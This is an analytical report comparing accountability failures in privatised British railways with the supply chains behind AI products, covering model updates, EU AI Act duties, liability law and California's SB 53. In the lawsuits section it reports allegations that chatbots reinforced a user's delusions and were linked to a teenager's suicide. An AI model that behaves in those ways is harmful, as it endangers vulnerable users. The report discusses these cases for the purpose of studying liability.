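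Relying more on standards would make decisions more consistent, and most companies told ORR they found standards helpful. Some worried that people who only check for compliance stop asking what the real risk is. Two organisations said standards had already made risk assessments less rigorous early in project design.

The answer also depends on which benefits a company counts. A freight industry group valued the deaths and injuries from derailments caused by badly maintained wagons at about £272,000. When it added damage, delay and other business costs, it estimated that eliminating these derailments was worth £8.1 million a year to the industry, with safety making up only 3 per cent of that. Those savings would be spread across several companies, so a company that counted only its own share might reject a repair that was well worth making for the railway as a whole.

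*Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026), a letter from two ORR directors a year after the review, describes some progress. RSSB had launched an online course on safety decisions, which had about 400 registrations. Network Rail had a new tool for comparing costs and benefits, which it had used on three recommendations from accident investigators. It accepted two, on managing trees and other vegetation beside the line. The third, which followed a collision at Salisbury, was to reconsider updating some of its older TPWS equipment. Network Rail decided that the update was not reasonably practicable. Parliament had made TPWS compulsory, but whether to improve it was again a matter of judgement.

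A precaution that is cheap for the company designing a train can also be very expensive for the company that later runs it. In its 2021 safety report, ORR described a driver on the East Coast Main Line who had reached 148 miles an hour where the limit was 125. The train had a speed limiter that the driver was supposed to set, but its software contained no overall maximum. Operators were responsible for running these trains safely, but only Hitachi, the manufacturer, could change the software. Until it did, the operators had to rely on urgent notices and extra briefings for drivers. The law requires operators to assess the risks of a new train before they bring it into service, but it does not require anyone to involve them in the design. By the time they make that assessment, the cheapest precautions may no longer be available.

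## How responsibility is divided among the firms behind an AI product

Most organisations that use AI are in a similar position to the train operators that had to wait for Hitachi to change its software. A hospital, for example, is responsible to its patients for what an AI system does, but another company controls the model inside it.

The firms that produce an AI product make up its supply chain. Chip makers sell processors to cloud companies, which rent out computing power, and data companies collect and label material for training. A model developer trains a general-purpose model and either hosts it or lets a cloud company do so. Vendors build products on the hosted model, usually by sending it requests over the internet and paying for each one. The deployer, the organisation that uses the product, may have a contract only with the vendor.

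### Who depends on whom

No public register records the ties between the firms behind an AI product. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) collected more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents dating from November 2022 to October 2026. They started with searches for 36 large AI companies and used a language model to pick out every relationship the documents described, which gave them a network of about 9,700 organisations. When they tried to check 50 of the relationships by hand, 45 matched the source on every point, one had a wrong detail, and they could not check the other four.

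Some of these supply chains are long. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients need a larger model, so those clients depend on OpenAI even if they don't deal with it directly.

The table covers established ties between companies. For each layer, the last column gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration. A lower number means a more concentrated layer.

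| Layer | Companies | Share of ties held by the top tenth | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38 |
| Whole network | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51 |

The top tenth's share fell during 2023 and has broadly risen since, which Cen and colleagues take as a sign of growing concentration. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which is a sign of falling concentration. The figures count publicly reported ties, so a press release about a small partnership can count as much as a contract worth billions, and a pair of companies in the news every month is counted many times. The industry would probably look even more concentrated if measured by revenue. The ranking of the layers is also uncertain, because the searches started from model developers and covered them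 best.

### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point along a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away.

A model developer doesn't know all the ways its customers use the model, and a deployer usually doesn't know how the developer trained or tested it. A proper risk assessment needs both kinds of knowledge, and Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no company has enough of both. They therefore doubt that laws based on risk assessment suit these products at all.

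Great North Eastern Railway had no contract with Balfour Beatty, which maintained the rails under its trains, but its managers could easily find out who did the work. By contrast, the companies behind an AI product can change from one use to the next. For example, one company's software may detect a face in a video and send the picture to a second company's service to identify the person, and the result may trigger an alert through a third company. If the first service finds no face, the other two are not used.

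*Position is Power* (2025) describes a common case in which firms cannot see each other's instructions to a model. Companies steer a model with system prompts, which are standing instructions that the model receives along with whatever the user types. The developer, the vendor and the deployer can each add some, but each sees only its own, so two instructions can conflict without either author knowing.

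Unequal bargaining power makes it harder for a firm to see beyond its own part of the product. A vendor's whole product may depend on a large developer, which has so many customers that it depends very little on any one of them. The vendor therefore usually has to accept the developer's standard terms, which tend to disclaim responsibility for what happens when people use the model. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that every boundary between organisations gives each side a chance to blame the other.

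Cobbe and colleagues based their conclusions on an analysis of contracts, law and how these services work. This is good evidence that companies lack information, but it doesn't show how often that hurts anyone.

### A triage assistant, from the model to the nurse

Suppose an Irish hospital buys an AI assistant that reads nurses' notes on patients arriving in the emergency department and suggests how urgently each one needs a doctor. The vendor, Larkfield, built the assistant on a model developed by Corvane and accesses the model through a cloud company. All three companies are invented, and the comparisons with the railway rely only on factual similarities.

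Before releasing the model, Corvane's testers find that it gives too much weight to the first symptom in a list. They write in a long document for customers that accuracy may fall "where inputs describe several problems". Larkfield's engineers think this refers to long inputs and don't tell the hospital. In the same way, Railtrack told Thames Trains about the history of signal SN109, but Thames Trains did not tell its new driver.

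Larkfield then tests the assistant on 3,000 past cases from two hospitals where nurses write in full sentences, but the Irish nurses use abbreviations. Their hospital reads and accepts the test report, much as Railtrack accepted a description of driver training that left out the line from Paddington to Ladbroke Grove.

The cloud company runs a filter that blocks replies about methods of self-harm. When a patient has taken an overdose, the filter sometimes deletes the model's reply, and Larkfield's software treats an empty reply as "no urgent signs found". Each choice is sensible on its own, but the cloud company has never seen Larkfield's code, and Larkfield doesn't know exactly what the filter blocks. On the railways, nobody checked the combined effect of stiffer suspensions and stronger locomotives, which together wore out the rails.

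Eight months later, Corvane updates the model without changing its name. The new version is better on average but slower to recognise heart attacks in younger women, and Larkfield's test results are for a version that is no longer available. Similarly, the overhead wires for the Heathrow Express went up after British Rail had laid out the signals at Paddington, and the wires changed what drivers could see.

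A nurse notices two such cases and tells the hospital's IT desk, which tells Larkfield. Larkfield reports the cases to the cloud company, because that is the company it pays, and Corvane never hears about them. In the rail case, Alison Forster's letter about SN109 at least reached the company that owned the signal.

Thirty other hospitals use the assistant, and each has seen one or two odd results and attributed them to chance. Larkfield could spot a pattern if all the hospitals reported their results, but other vendors' medical products run on the same model, and only Corvane could connect results across vendors. Railtrack had a full record of the trains that passed signal SN109 at red and failed to act on it, whereas here no one has such a record.

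The hospital could have prevented some of this by itself, without knowing how Corvane trained the model. If it had tested the assistant on a few hundred of its own past cases, it would probably have found the trouble with abbreviations, and repeating the test regularly might have revealed the change in the model.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li propose a more formal version of this in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026). The deployer writes down what the model must and must not do, groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, and refuses any update that fails. Separate groups matter because an update can raise the average score while making the model worse at one dangerous kind of case, as Corvane's did. But a deployer can refuse an update only if the old version is still available. If the developer has already replaced the model under the same name, the tests can only reveal the change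 afterwards, and the hospital may have to switch the assistant off.

### When the model changes

In August 2025 three bugs affected Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. They misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests and put stray characters in some replies. Chishti and colleagues, citing Anthropic's report on the incident, stress that customers' connection to the model had not changed, so nothing on their side would have explained the drop in quality.

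A change that isn't a fault can still break something downstream. Chishti and colleagues also cite a 2023 finding that the share of GPT-4's code that would run as supplied fell from 52 to 10 per cent in three months. This drop overstated how much worse the code had become, because the later version often put formatting marks around it. A person would ignore those marks, but a program designed to take bare code could not.

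In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), Mika Facchini of the Technical University of Munich tested how long the results of an audit remain true. Facchini asked models from several developers to act as an investment fund and decide whether to back a start-up and how much to invest. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave graduates of elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. A year later, the model offered under that name gave them €12,966 more, and the overall pattern of its biases had changed by more than chance would easily explain. Facchini could not establish why, because the 2025 replies did not show which version of the model had produced them.

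The old audit would still have been right about the direction of the bias, though not its size, because every model favoured elite graduates in all 16 comparable runs. The bias could also change form. Among the founders it funded, the first DeepSeek model in the study gave elite graduates €30,435 more than others. Among those its successor funded, the gap was only €9,403, so a test of the amounts alone would have shown an improvement, but elite graduates' advantage in the chance of getting any money had grown from 7 to 33 percentage points.

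Facchini also read what the companies promise about changes:

| Company | Notice it says it will give before retiring a standard model | What happened to the model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Still in service |
| Google | None stated | About 3½ months' notice |
| Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed in May 2026 |

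The companies make these promises in documentation that they can edit. None of the public contracts guaranteed a stable model or a period of notice, though large customers may negotiate better terms in private. On 8 October 2026 Google began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to that model's successor. It announced this on a web page, but nothing in the replies showed the switch.

The most abrupt change of 2026 came from the US government, which is outside the supply chain. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order arrived at 5.21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Railtrack similarly slowed trains all over the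 country after the Hatfield crash because it could not reliably tell which rails were unsafe.

Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also had to wait for those companies to restore them. Anthropic's other models had stayed available, so a vendor could have switched to one of them if it had already tested its product on that model. Facchini notes that Fable 5 came back with the same weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how a model behaves) but a new safety filter, so a careful vendor would have tested its product again before turning it back on.

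### Why rules for the deployer are not enough

Most regulation of a hospital, bank or broadcaster applies to the organisation that serves the public. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that such regulation is unlikely to work on its own. A deployer may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage, for one of three reasons: a supplier may keep the information confidential, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk, or the risk may come from a combination of parts and appear only when someone uses the finished product. The third reason applies to the risk created by the combination of the cloud company's filter and Larkfield's treatment of empty replies.

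Their paper is mainly about AI agents, which act without waiting for a person's approval. The argument is weaker for the triage assistant, since a nurse who reads its suggestion can overrule it. But the nurse must first notice that something is wrong, and Reed and colleagues warn that people who check an AI system's advice may come to approve it automatically.

One objection is that giving duties to more companies makes each of them less careful, as may have happened at Hatfield, where Railtrack and Balfour Beatty were both responsible for the rail. Reed and colleagues partly address this by keeping the deployer as the main duty holder, because it decides where and how to use the system. Suppliers would be responsible for what they know and control.

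One of several suggested ways to reach suppliers is through their customers' contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already requires financial firms that outsource important work to make the supplier promise to disclose developments that could seriously affect that work, co-operate with the regulator, and allow access to its data and premises. Technology suppliers responded by writing special terms for financial customers. This worked because many firms with a lot of money to spend had to ask for the same thing, and a single hospital would have much less influence.

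The Treasury can also place a supplier under direct supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. In July 2026 Reed and colleagues expected this to happen to major AI companies by the end of the year. Regulators could take the milder step of publishing a list of what deployers should ask their suppliers. Suppliers would not have to answer, but they would find it harder to justify refusing. Microsoft, which hosts AI models, paid for the research, although these proposals would mean more regulation for companies like it.

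### What European law makes firms tell one another

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 goes furthest in setting out who must inform whom. It places duties on developers of general-purpose models and on everyone involved in "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or education. It calls Corvane and Larkfield "providers" and the hospital a "deployer". For the triage assistant, the main duties are:

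| Who informs whom | What they must provide | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane to Larkfield | Up-to-date documents on what the model can and cannot do and how to build it into a product | 2 August 2025 |
| Suppliers of other parts and services to Larkfield | The information, technical access and help that a written agreement sets out | High-risk date |
| Larkfield to the hospital | Instructions covering accuracy, known risks and human oversight | High-risk date |
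| The hospital to Larkfield | Any reason to think the assistant is dangerous, and any serious incident | High-risk date |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply to most systems from 2 August 2026. An amending law, which the law firm Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. The listed uses include emergency triage, and National Law Review names medical devices among the products, so Larkfield's lawyers would have to work out how both categories apply.

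The amendment did not postpone the model developers' duties, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those developers. For more than two years, therefore, the Act requires Corvane to inform Larkfield but does not yet require Larkfield to inform the hospital, or the hospital to report back. Other laws, such as those on medical devices, may fill some of that gap.

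Corvane's documents will also be general. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer has to record known weaknesses in its training data but doesn't have to work out what they mean for each customer. Corvane could hardly do that for a triage tool it has never heard of, so Larkfield has to work out how the weaknesses affect the tool. In the example, Larkfield's engineers misread the relevant sentence.

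The Act does not appear to set a notice period for changing a model that someone else's high-risk system depends on. Facchini finds this gap striking because the Act requires the vendor to monitor its system for as long as it is in use. Corvane must keep its documents current, but it can update them on the day it changes the model.

A hospital can also take on the vendor's duties. If its staff set up a general-purpose chatbot to do triage, the hospital counts as the provider of a high-risk system. When the Act was in draft, Cobbe and colleagues criticised this kind of rule for making organisations responsible for design work they had no part in and could not inspect. The final text requires the original provider to co-operate and hand over the necessary information, but a provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating, for example in its standard terms, that customers must not turn its system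 into a high-risk one.

### Compared with the railway's duty to co-operate

Since 2006, train operators and track managers on the railway have had a duty to co-operate with each other, whether or not they have a contract. The duty is not limited to a list of documents, so it also covers problems nobody foresaw.

The AI Act is more specific, which makes it easier for a company to know what it must send and for an official to check that it did. But the information mostly moves one step at a time between companies that already deal with each other. The nurse's report about heart attacks would go from the hospital to Larkfield, and the Act does not clearly require Larkfield to pass it on to Corvane. If Larkfield passes it on and Corvane ignores it, Larkfield can complain to the AI Office that Corvane has broken the Act, much as Forster could have gone to the Railway Inspectorate. Larkfield would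 have to identify a duty that Corvane had breached, though, and there may not be one.

Rail's general duty to co-operate would be hard to copy in AI. Network Rail deals with a few dozen train operators and can meet all of them. A large model developer may have many thousands of business customers, most of which it knows only by account name. It could not discuss each update with all of them, and their wishes would conflict because a change that harms one vendor can help another. Facchini proposes narrower duties that would work at that scale. Developers would have to announce changes in advance, keep fixed versions stable and mark every reply with the version that produced it. Under these duties, Larkfield would have been warned to repeat its tests, but the nurse's report would still not have reached Corvane.

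### Where the comparison breaks down

Critics of rail privatisation could compare the new companies with British Rail, but the AI industry was never a single organisation. Its supply chain developed as separate firms because specialising was cheaper, so there is no earlier, unified industry whose safety record could serve as a standard, and no obvious equivalent of Great British Railways. Some AI products do come from one company. Google designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and builds them into its own services, and if one of those services fails, some manager at Google has authority over every part.

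Railtrack dealt with every train operator and, at first, approved their safety plans. No AI company has such a central role. Google has the most connections in the network that Cen and colleagues mapped, but it has no say over a product built on OpenAI's models and hosted by Microsoft. In 2023 Cobbe and colleagues found that suppliers typically made few checks, if any, on who was using a hosted model and why.

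This difference lets Larkfield move to another developer if it is unhappy, as a train operator using Railtrack's track could not, though Larkfield would have to test everything again. But if most vendors come to rely on the same few models, one fault could affect many products at once, with no company or official responsible for watching all of them.

Models also change much faster than track. The rail that shattered near Hatfield had lasted about five years, which was unusually short. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that developers retire hosted models within 12 to 18 months of general release. A train operator's safety certificate is valid for five years, and in that time a hospital's AI assistant might run on three to five successive models. Rail companies have to assess a material change before they make it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) warns that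 a change of model can alter how a regulated product behaves without a visible change to the product's code, so the company that should assess the change may not know about it.

However, a developer that understands a fault in a hosted model can sometimes correct it for every customer in a day, although a bad update spreads just as quickly. After Hatfield, Railtrack took seven months to restore a near-normal timetable because workers had to inspect and replace rails one site at a time.

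A hospital can avoid unannounced updates by running an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download the weights, on its own computers. The model then changes only when the hospital's staff change it, and Facchini accepts that an ordinary audit works in that case. But the hospital takes on work that a host would have done, and nobody can correct a fault remotely. The developer may have no contract with the hospital, no record that it uses the model and no interest in its problems, so the hospital might have nobody to ask why the model had underrated a heart attack. The AI Act also exempts developers of free and open-source models from the duty to supply documents to those who build on them, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

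## Who can be held liable when several firms contributed

If the triage assistant underrated a woman's heart attack and she died, the hospital, Larkfield and Corvane might all have contributed. Her family would have to find out which of them could be held liable. Courts faced similar problems after the four railway accidents between 1997 and 2002. They convicted four companies, all under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, but did not convict anyone of manslaughter.

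| Accident | Defendant | Charge | Outcome | Fine | Years after accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southall, 1997 | Great Western Trains | Manslaughter | Failed on a judge's ruling | None | 1.8 |
| | Great Western Trains | Health and safety | Pleaded guilty | £1.5 million | 1.9 |
| Ladbroke Grove, 1999 | Thames Trains | Health and safety | Pleaded guilty | £2 million | 4.5 |
| | Network Rail, for Railtrack | Health and safety | Pleaded guilty | £4 million | 7.5 |
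| Hatfield, 2000 | Balfour Beatty | Manslaughter | Acquitted on the judge's direction | None | 4.7 |
| | Balfour Beatty | Health and safety | Pleaded guilty | £10 million, cut to £7.5 million on appeal | 5.0 |
| | Network Rail, for Railtrack | Manslaughter | Dismissed before trial | None | 3.9 |
| | Network Rail, for Railtrack | Health and safety | Convicted | £3.5 million | 5.0 |
| | Five managers | Manslaughter, and health and safety | Acquitted of both | None | 4.9 |
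| Potters Bar, 2002 | Network Rail, for Railtrack | Health and safety | Pleaded guilty | £3 million | 9.0 |
| | Jarvis Rail | Health and safety | Regulator dropped the case | None | 8.9 |

After the appeal, the fines totalled £21.5 million for accidents that killed 49 people. The £2 million fine on Thames Trains was a record at the time, according to 4NI's *Thames Trains fined £2m over Ladbrook Grove crash* (2004). But these were large companies, and Great Western's fine was about 0.5 per cent of its annual turnover.

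After the Hatfield crash, the court had to divide the blame between Railtrack, which owned the track, and Balfour Beatty, which maintained it. The Independent's *Balfour Beatty fined £10m for Hatfield disaster* reports that Mr Justice Mackay thought Balfour Beatty "two or three times" as culpable as Railtrack. He also called the separation of track ownership from maintenance "one of the indefensible features" of privatisation. The Court of Appeal later found the gap between the two fines too wide. *Death at work* (Forlin, 2006) explains that the Court of Appeal criticised the prosecution for not concentrating from the start on Railtrack's failures to grind the rails regularly and replace the defective one. The division of blame had depended partly on which failures the prosecutors emphasised.

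At Potters Bar, which company was held liable depended on which still had money. Jarvis had maintained the points, and the regulator thought it had enough evidence to convict. But Jarvis was insolvent and would not have been represented in court. ORR's *Potters Bar Prosecution* explains that a trial without a defence would have delayed Network Rail's sentence and incurred costs nobody could recover, and that some of the bereaved families saw little value in it. Network Rail, which relied on public subsidy, therefore paid the only fine, for Railtrack's failure to set proper standards for installing, inspecting and maintaining the stretcher bars.

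### Why the manslaughter charges failed

A person commits gross negligence manslaughter by causing a death through a breach of a duty of care so bad that a jury considers it criminal. Great Western faced seven counts of this offence, one for each person who died at Southall, for running the express with both warning systems off.

The trial judge ruled that a jury could convict a company of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. Lawyers call this the identification principle. Prosecutors had charged no employee except the driver. Great Western then admitted the health and safety offence, and the judge fined it for "a serious fault of senior management". Unlike manslaughter, that offence did not require him to find any one manager personally guilty.

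In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether this was right. The government's barrister, Richard Lissack, argued that the company itself had a duty to run trains safely and had broken it, whoever inside the company was at fault. He also suggested that several minor management failures could add up to gross negligence. The judges rejected both arguments and said any change to the law was for Parliament to make. The Law Commission, the official law reform body, had given Parliament a draft bill almost four years earlier.

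The identification principle protects a well-run company from a manslaughter conviction when one employee ignores sound instructions, but it also protects badly run companies if they are large enough. The director who sets the rules in a small firm may also supervise the work. In a large firm, a director approves a budget, a manager cuts an inspection and a supervisor misreads a report, and perhaps none of them is grossly negligent alone. When the Law Commission reported in 1996, it knew of only one company that had been successfully prosecuted for manslaughter, and that company was small enough for its managing director to run its daily work.

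Prosecutors could bring health and safety charges without finding a guilty individual, because the duty under the 1974 Act falls on the employer itself. Many bereaved families thought a health and safety conviction too mild for what had happened.

### What the 2007 Act changed

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, in force since April 2008, removed the need to find one guilty senior person. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and is a gross breach of its duty of care to the person who died. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Senior managers' failings must be a substantial element of the breach, but need not be gross in themselves.

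*Corporate Manslaughter*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, confirms that they can now add together the failings of several people within an organisation. The jury can also consider earlier near misses, cost cutting, and attitudes that encouraged people to break safety rules. At a trial over Ladbroke Grove, the eight trains that had already passed signal SN109 at red would have been strong evidence. The sentencing guideline gives a range of fines from £180,000 to £20 million.

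However, under the guidance, prosecutors should consider each organisation in a chain separately. Suppose four managers in one company each make a moderate mistake and a passenger dies. A jury can weigh the four mistakes together and may find a gross breach. If the managers work for four different companies, each company has made only one moderate mistake, and perhaps none has committed manslaughter. Breaking up a railway can therefore prevent a manslaughter conviction that would have been possible against a single company.

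A company can still be guilty because of how it manages its suppliers. If Railtrack had never checked its contractors' work, that would have been its own failing. But this applies only if a company had a duty to check, and in some supply chains it may be hard to show that any company did.

The Act has led to few convictions. Roper blames the complexity of enforcement more than the requirement to prove senior management's involvement, and thinks it unfair to call the Act a failure. A much larger test may come from the fire that killed 72 people in 2017 at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats. In September 2026 police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, and Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that decisions are due by June 2027. Lawyers told Law360, in *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry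 To Trial*, that the number of possible defendants and the complex chains of responsibility would make the cases difficult.

Parliament has since relaxed the identification principle for other crimes. Irwin Mitchell's *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2026) explains that from 29 June 2026 a company is liable for any offence that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The new rule covers people further down a company than the old "directing mind" test did. But a senior manager must still have committed the offence, so the rule does not cover cases where many people in several companies each did something slightly wrong.

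### A failure that two companies shared

The 2016 tram crash at Sandilands shows what health and safety law can do about a shared failure. Transport for London (TfL) owned the tracks and the tunnel before the curve, and Tram Operations Limited (TOL) employed the drivers. The tunnel was poorly lit, and a driver became disoriented and took the curve too fast. Neither company had properly assessed the risk of a tram overturning there. In *R (Office of Rail and Road) -v- Transport for London*, the sentencing judge called this "a joint failure" (Fraser, 2023).

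TOL's head of safety had thought the company should not suggest improvements to the track or tunnel, because it did not control them. But TOL's contract with TfL required it to report on safety. Nine days before the crash, a passenger emailed TfL to say that another tram had taken the same curve so fast that she was thrown across the carriage and hurt. TfL promptly passed the email to TOL but did not follow it up. TOL asked the passenger for more details but did not warn its drivers.

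Both companies pleaded guilty to health and safety offences. Fraser found more aggravating features in TOL's conduct, but he fined TfL £10 million and TOL £4 million because TfL's turnover was so much larger. He accepted that the public might end up paying both fines through taxes or fares. The case took nearly seven years, and a jury acquitted the driver. But the prosecution did not have to decide which company was really to blame, because each had its own duty and could not use the other's failure as an excuse.

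### Suing the makers of an AI product

For most people harmed by an AI product, a civil claim for compensation is more realistic than a prosecution. In an ordinary negligence claim, they have to prove that a company was careless. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for a machine's failure generally depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the failure and what precautions the defendant took. An AI system's mistakes can be hard to foresee, and the evidence about them may be held by a company the claimant has never heard of.

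The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, removes the need to prove carelessness. It treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker is liable if it is defective and causes certain kinds of harm. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Privacy, lists psychological harm among these and expects more claims. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, unless the company proves otherwise, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains. They can do this, for example, when the technology is so complex that the claimant would find proof excessively difficult.

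For the triage assistant, Larkfield would be the manufacturer. Corvane could also be liable if its model counted as a defective component, which is likely even though Larkfield accesses it over the internet. If both are liable, the patient's family can claim the full amount from either, without having to work out how much each was at fault. The firm that pays can then try to recover a share from the other.

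The directive also deals fairly well with faults between components, such as the clash between the cloud company's filter and Larkfield's handling of empty replies. The cloud company could say that its filter worked as intended, and a component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the finished product. But Larkfield is liable for that product as a whole, which is close to making one company the duty holder for an interface.

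The hospital would not usually be liable under the directive, because it did not make the assistant, so the family would have to sue it for negligence. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims of this kind. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. It would also have helped people with losses that product liability does not cover, such as a job applicant whom a biased system rejected. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

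Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that about a third of them had published draft bills by June. If a country is late, someone harmed there cannot normally rely on the directive against a private company. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction to the text settled that the new rules cover only products that reach the market after 8 December. An assistant the hospital bought earlier would stay under the old rules unless a later update changed it substantially.

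### How contracts move the cost

Under the directive, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. But contracts largely determine which company pays in the end. Standard terms for hosted models commonly cap the supplier's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and may require the customer to cover claims arising from its own use of the model.

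Suppose Larkfield pays €80,000 a year for access to Corvane's model, under a contract that caps both suppliers' liability at that amount. A court orders Larkfield to pay the family €1.5 million for a defect that came entirely from the model. Larkfield can recover €80,000, and it or its insurer must pay the other €1.42 million. If that bankrupts Larkfield, the family can still pursue Corvane, because the cap does not bind them. The families of the Potters Bar victims had no other firm that could take Jarvis's place in the criminal courts.

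Some large developers promise to defend business customers against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. They rarely offer similar protection against injury claims, which depend much more on how the customer uses the model.

### Two American lawsuits

American courts have begun to consider how far liability extends beyond the company whose name is on the product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who died by suicide sued Google as well as the developer of the chatbot he had been using and the developer's founders. She alleged that Google had contributed technology, computing power and expertise. Google replied that it had not made or run the chatbot.

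In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component part, and for aiding the developer, if the mother proved her allegations. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how much responsibility a technology supplier should bear.

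In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son had killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. The estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusions about his mother, and that Microsoft had approved the model's release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If a court accepted the argument against Microsoft, a company that reviews a partner's model could be liable for approving it too easily. Companies might then review their partners' models more carefully, or decide not to review them at all.

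### Watching one another, or keeping quiet

The main argument for making several companies liable is that each will then watch the others. If Larkfield has to pay for faults in Corvane's model, it has a reason to test the model, ask about known weaknesses and choose a more open supplier. Its insurer may insist on all three. These companies can act before anyone is hurt and may understand the product better than a regulator does.

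The railway cases give this argument only limited support. Railtrack and Balfour Beatty were both responsible for the rail at Hatfield, and TfL and TOL both had duties at Sandilands, yet neither pair adequately checked each other's work. Liability probably works best when a company can see what its partner is doing and has enough bargaining power to demand changes. TfL had that visibility and bargaining power, but Larkfield would have little of either, and the cap on Corvane's liability would give Corvane less reason to be careful.

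Liability can also discourage people from admitting mistakes. If a Corvane engineer reports in a memo that the model misses heart attacks in younger women, the memo could help the company fix the problem, but it could also help a claimant win in court. The company's lawyers may prefer that nobody writes it, because a court can more easily punish a company for withholding a document than for never creating one. The directive reduces the benefit of staying ignorant, because a company that argues a defect was undiscoverable must show that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed it, not just that the company failed to look.

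Parliament separated investigation from blame by creating the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which shields its witnesses' statements from prosecutors. In the Sandilands case, TfL and TOL wanted Fraser to rely heavily on RAIB's report when deciding how culpable they were. He refused because the report stated that determining culpability was not its purpose, and because he had heard experts at the driver's trial who had not given evidence to RAIB. The prosecution could therefore proceed without using the safety investigation against the people who had helped it.

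But this protection applies only once there is an investigation, and an independent investigator can't make up for an employer whose staff are afraid to report mistakes. The driver in the near miss nine days earlier had not reported it, and Fraser thought he might have feared disciplinary action, as other drivers did. TOL relied on drivers to report their own mistakes and sometimes punished them when they did. Well before the crash, the regulator had suggested changing that system.

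AI companies have no equivalent of RAIB. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system will have to report serious incidents to a national authority that also enforces the Act. Larkfield would describe the patient's death to officials who could penalise it, much as railway witnesses gave their accounts to the Health and Safety Executive when it both investigated accidents and prosecuted companies.

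## Flexible duties in AI law and company safety frameworks

Liability law applies after somebody has been hurt. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now also have rules on what developers of the most powerful AI models must do beforehand. Most of these rules set the goal of preventing disasters and let each company choose how to reach it. British law takes a similar approach when it requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable".

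Some developers had already published safety frameworks, in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one by early 2025, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted four that had done so. California's legislators approved of the practice but thought some developers were reporting too little. In September 2025 the state made frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

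### A promise the company writes itself

California's law, SB 53, covers "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including:

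- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe
- the precautions it takes when a model crosses one
- its use of outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased models from theft
- the risks of using its own models internally

SB 53 doesn't set the thresholds, name the tests or require any particular precaution. Nor does it require an official to accept or reject the framework. A train operator's safety case was likewise a set of promises the operator had to keep, but Railtrack, and later the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had to accept it before the trains could run.

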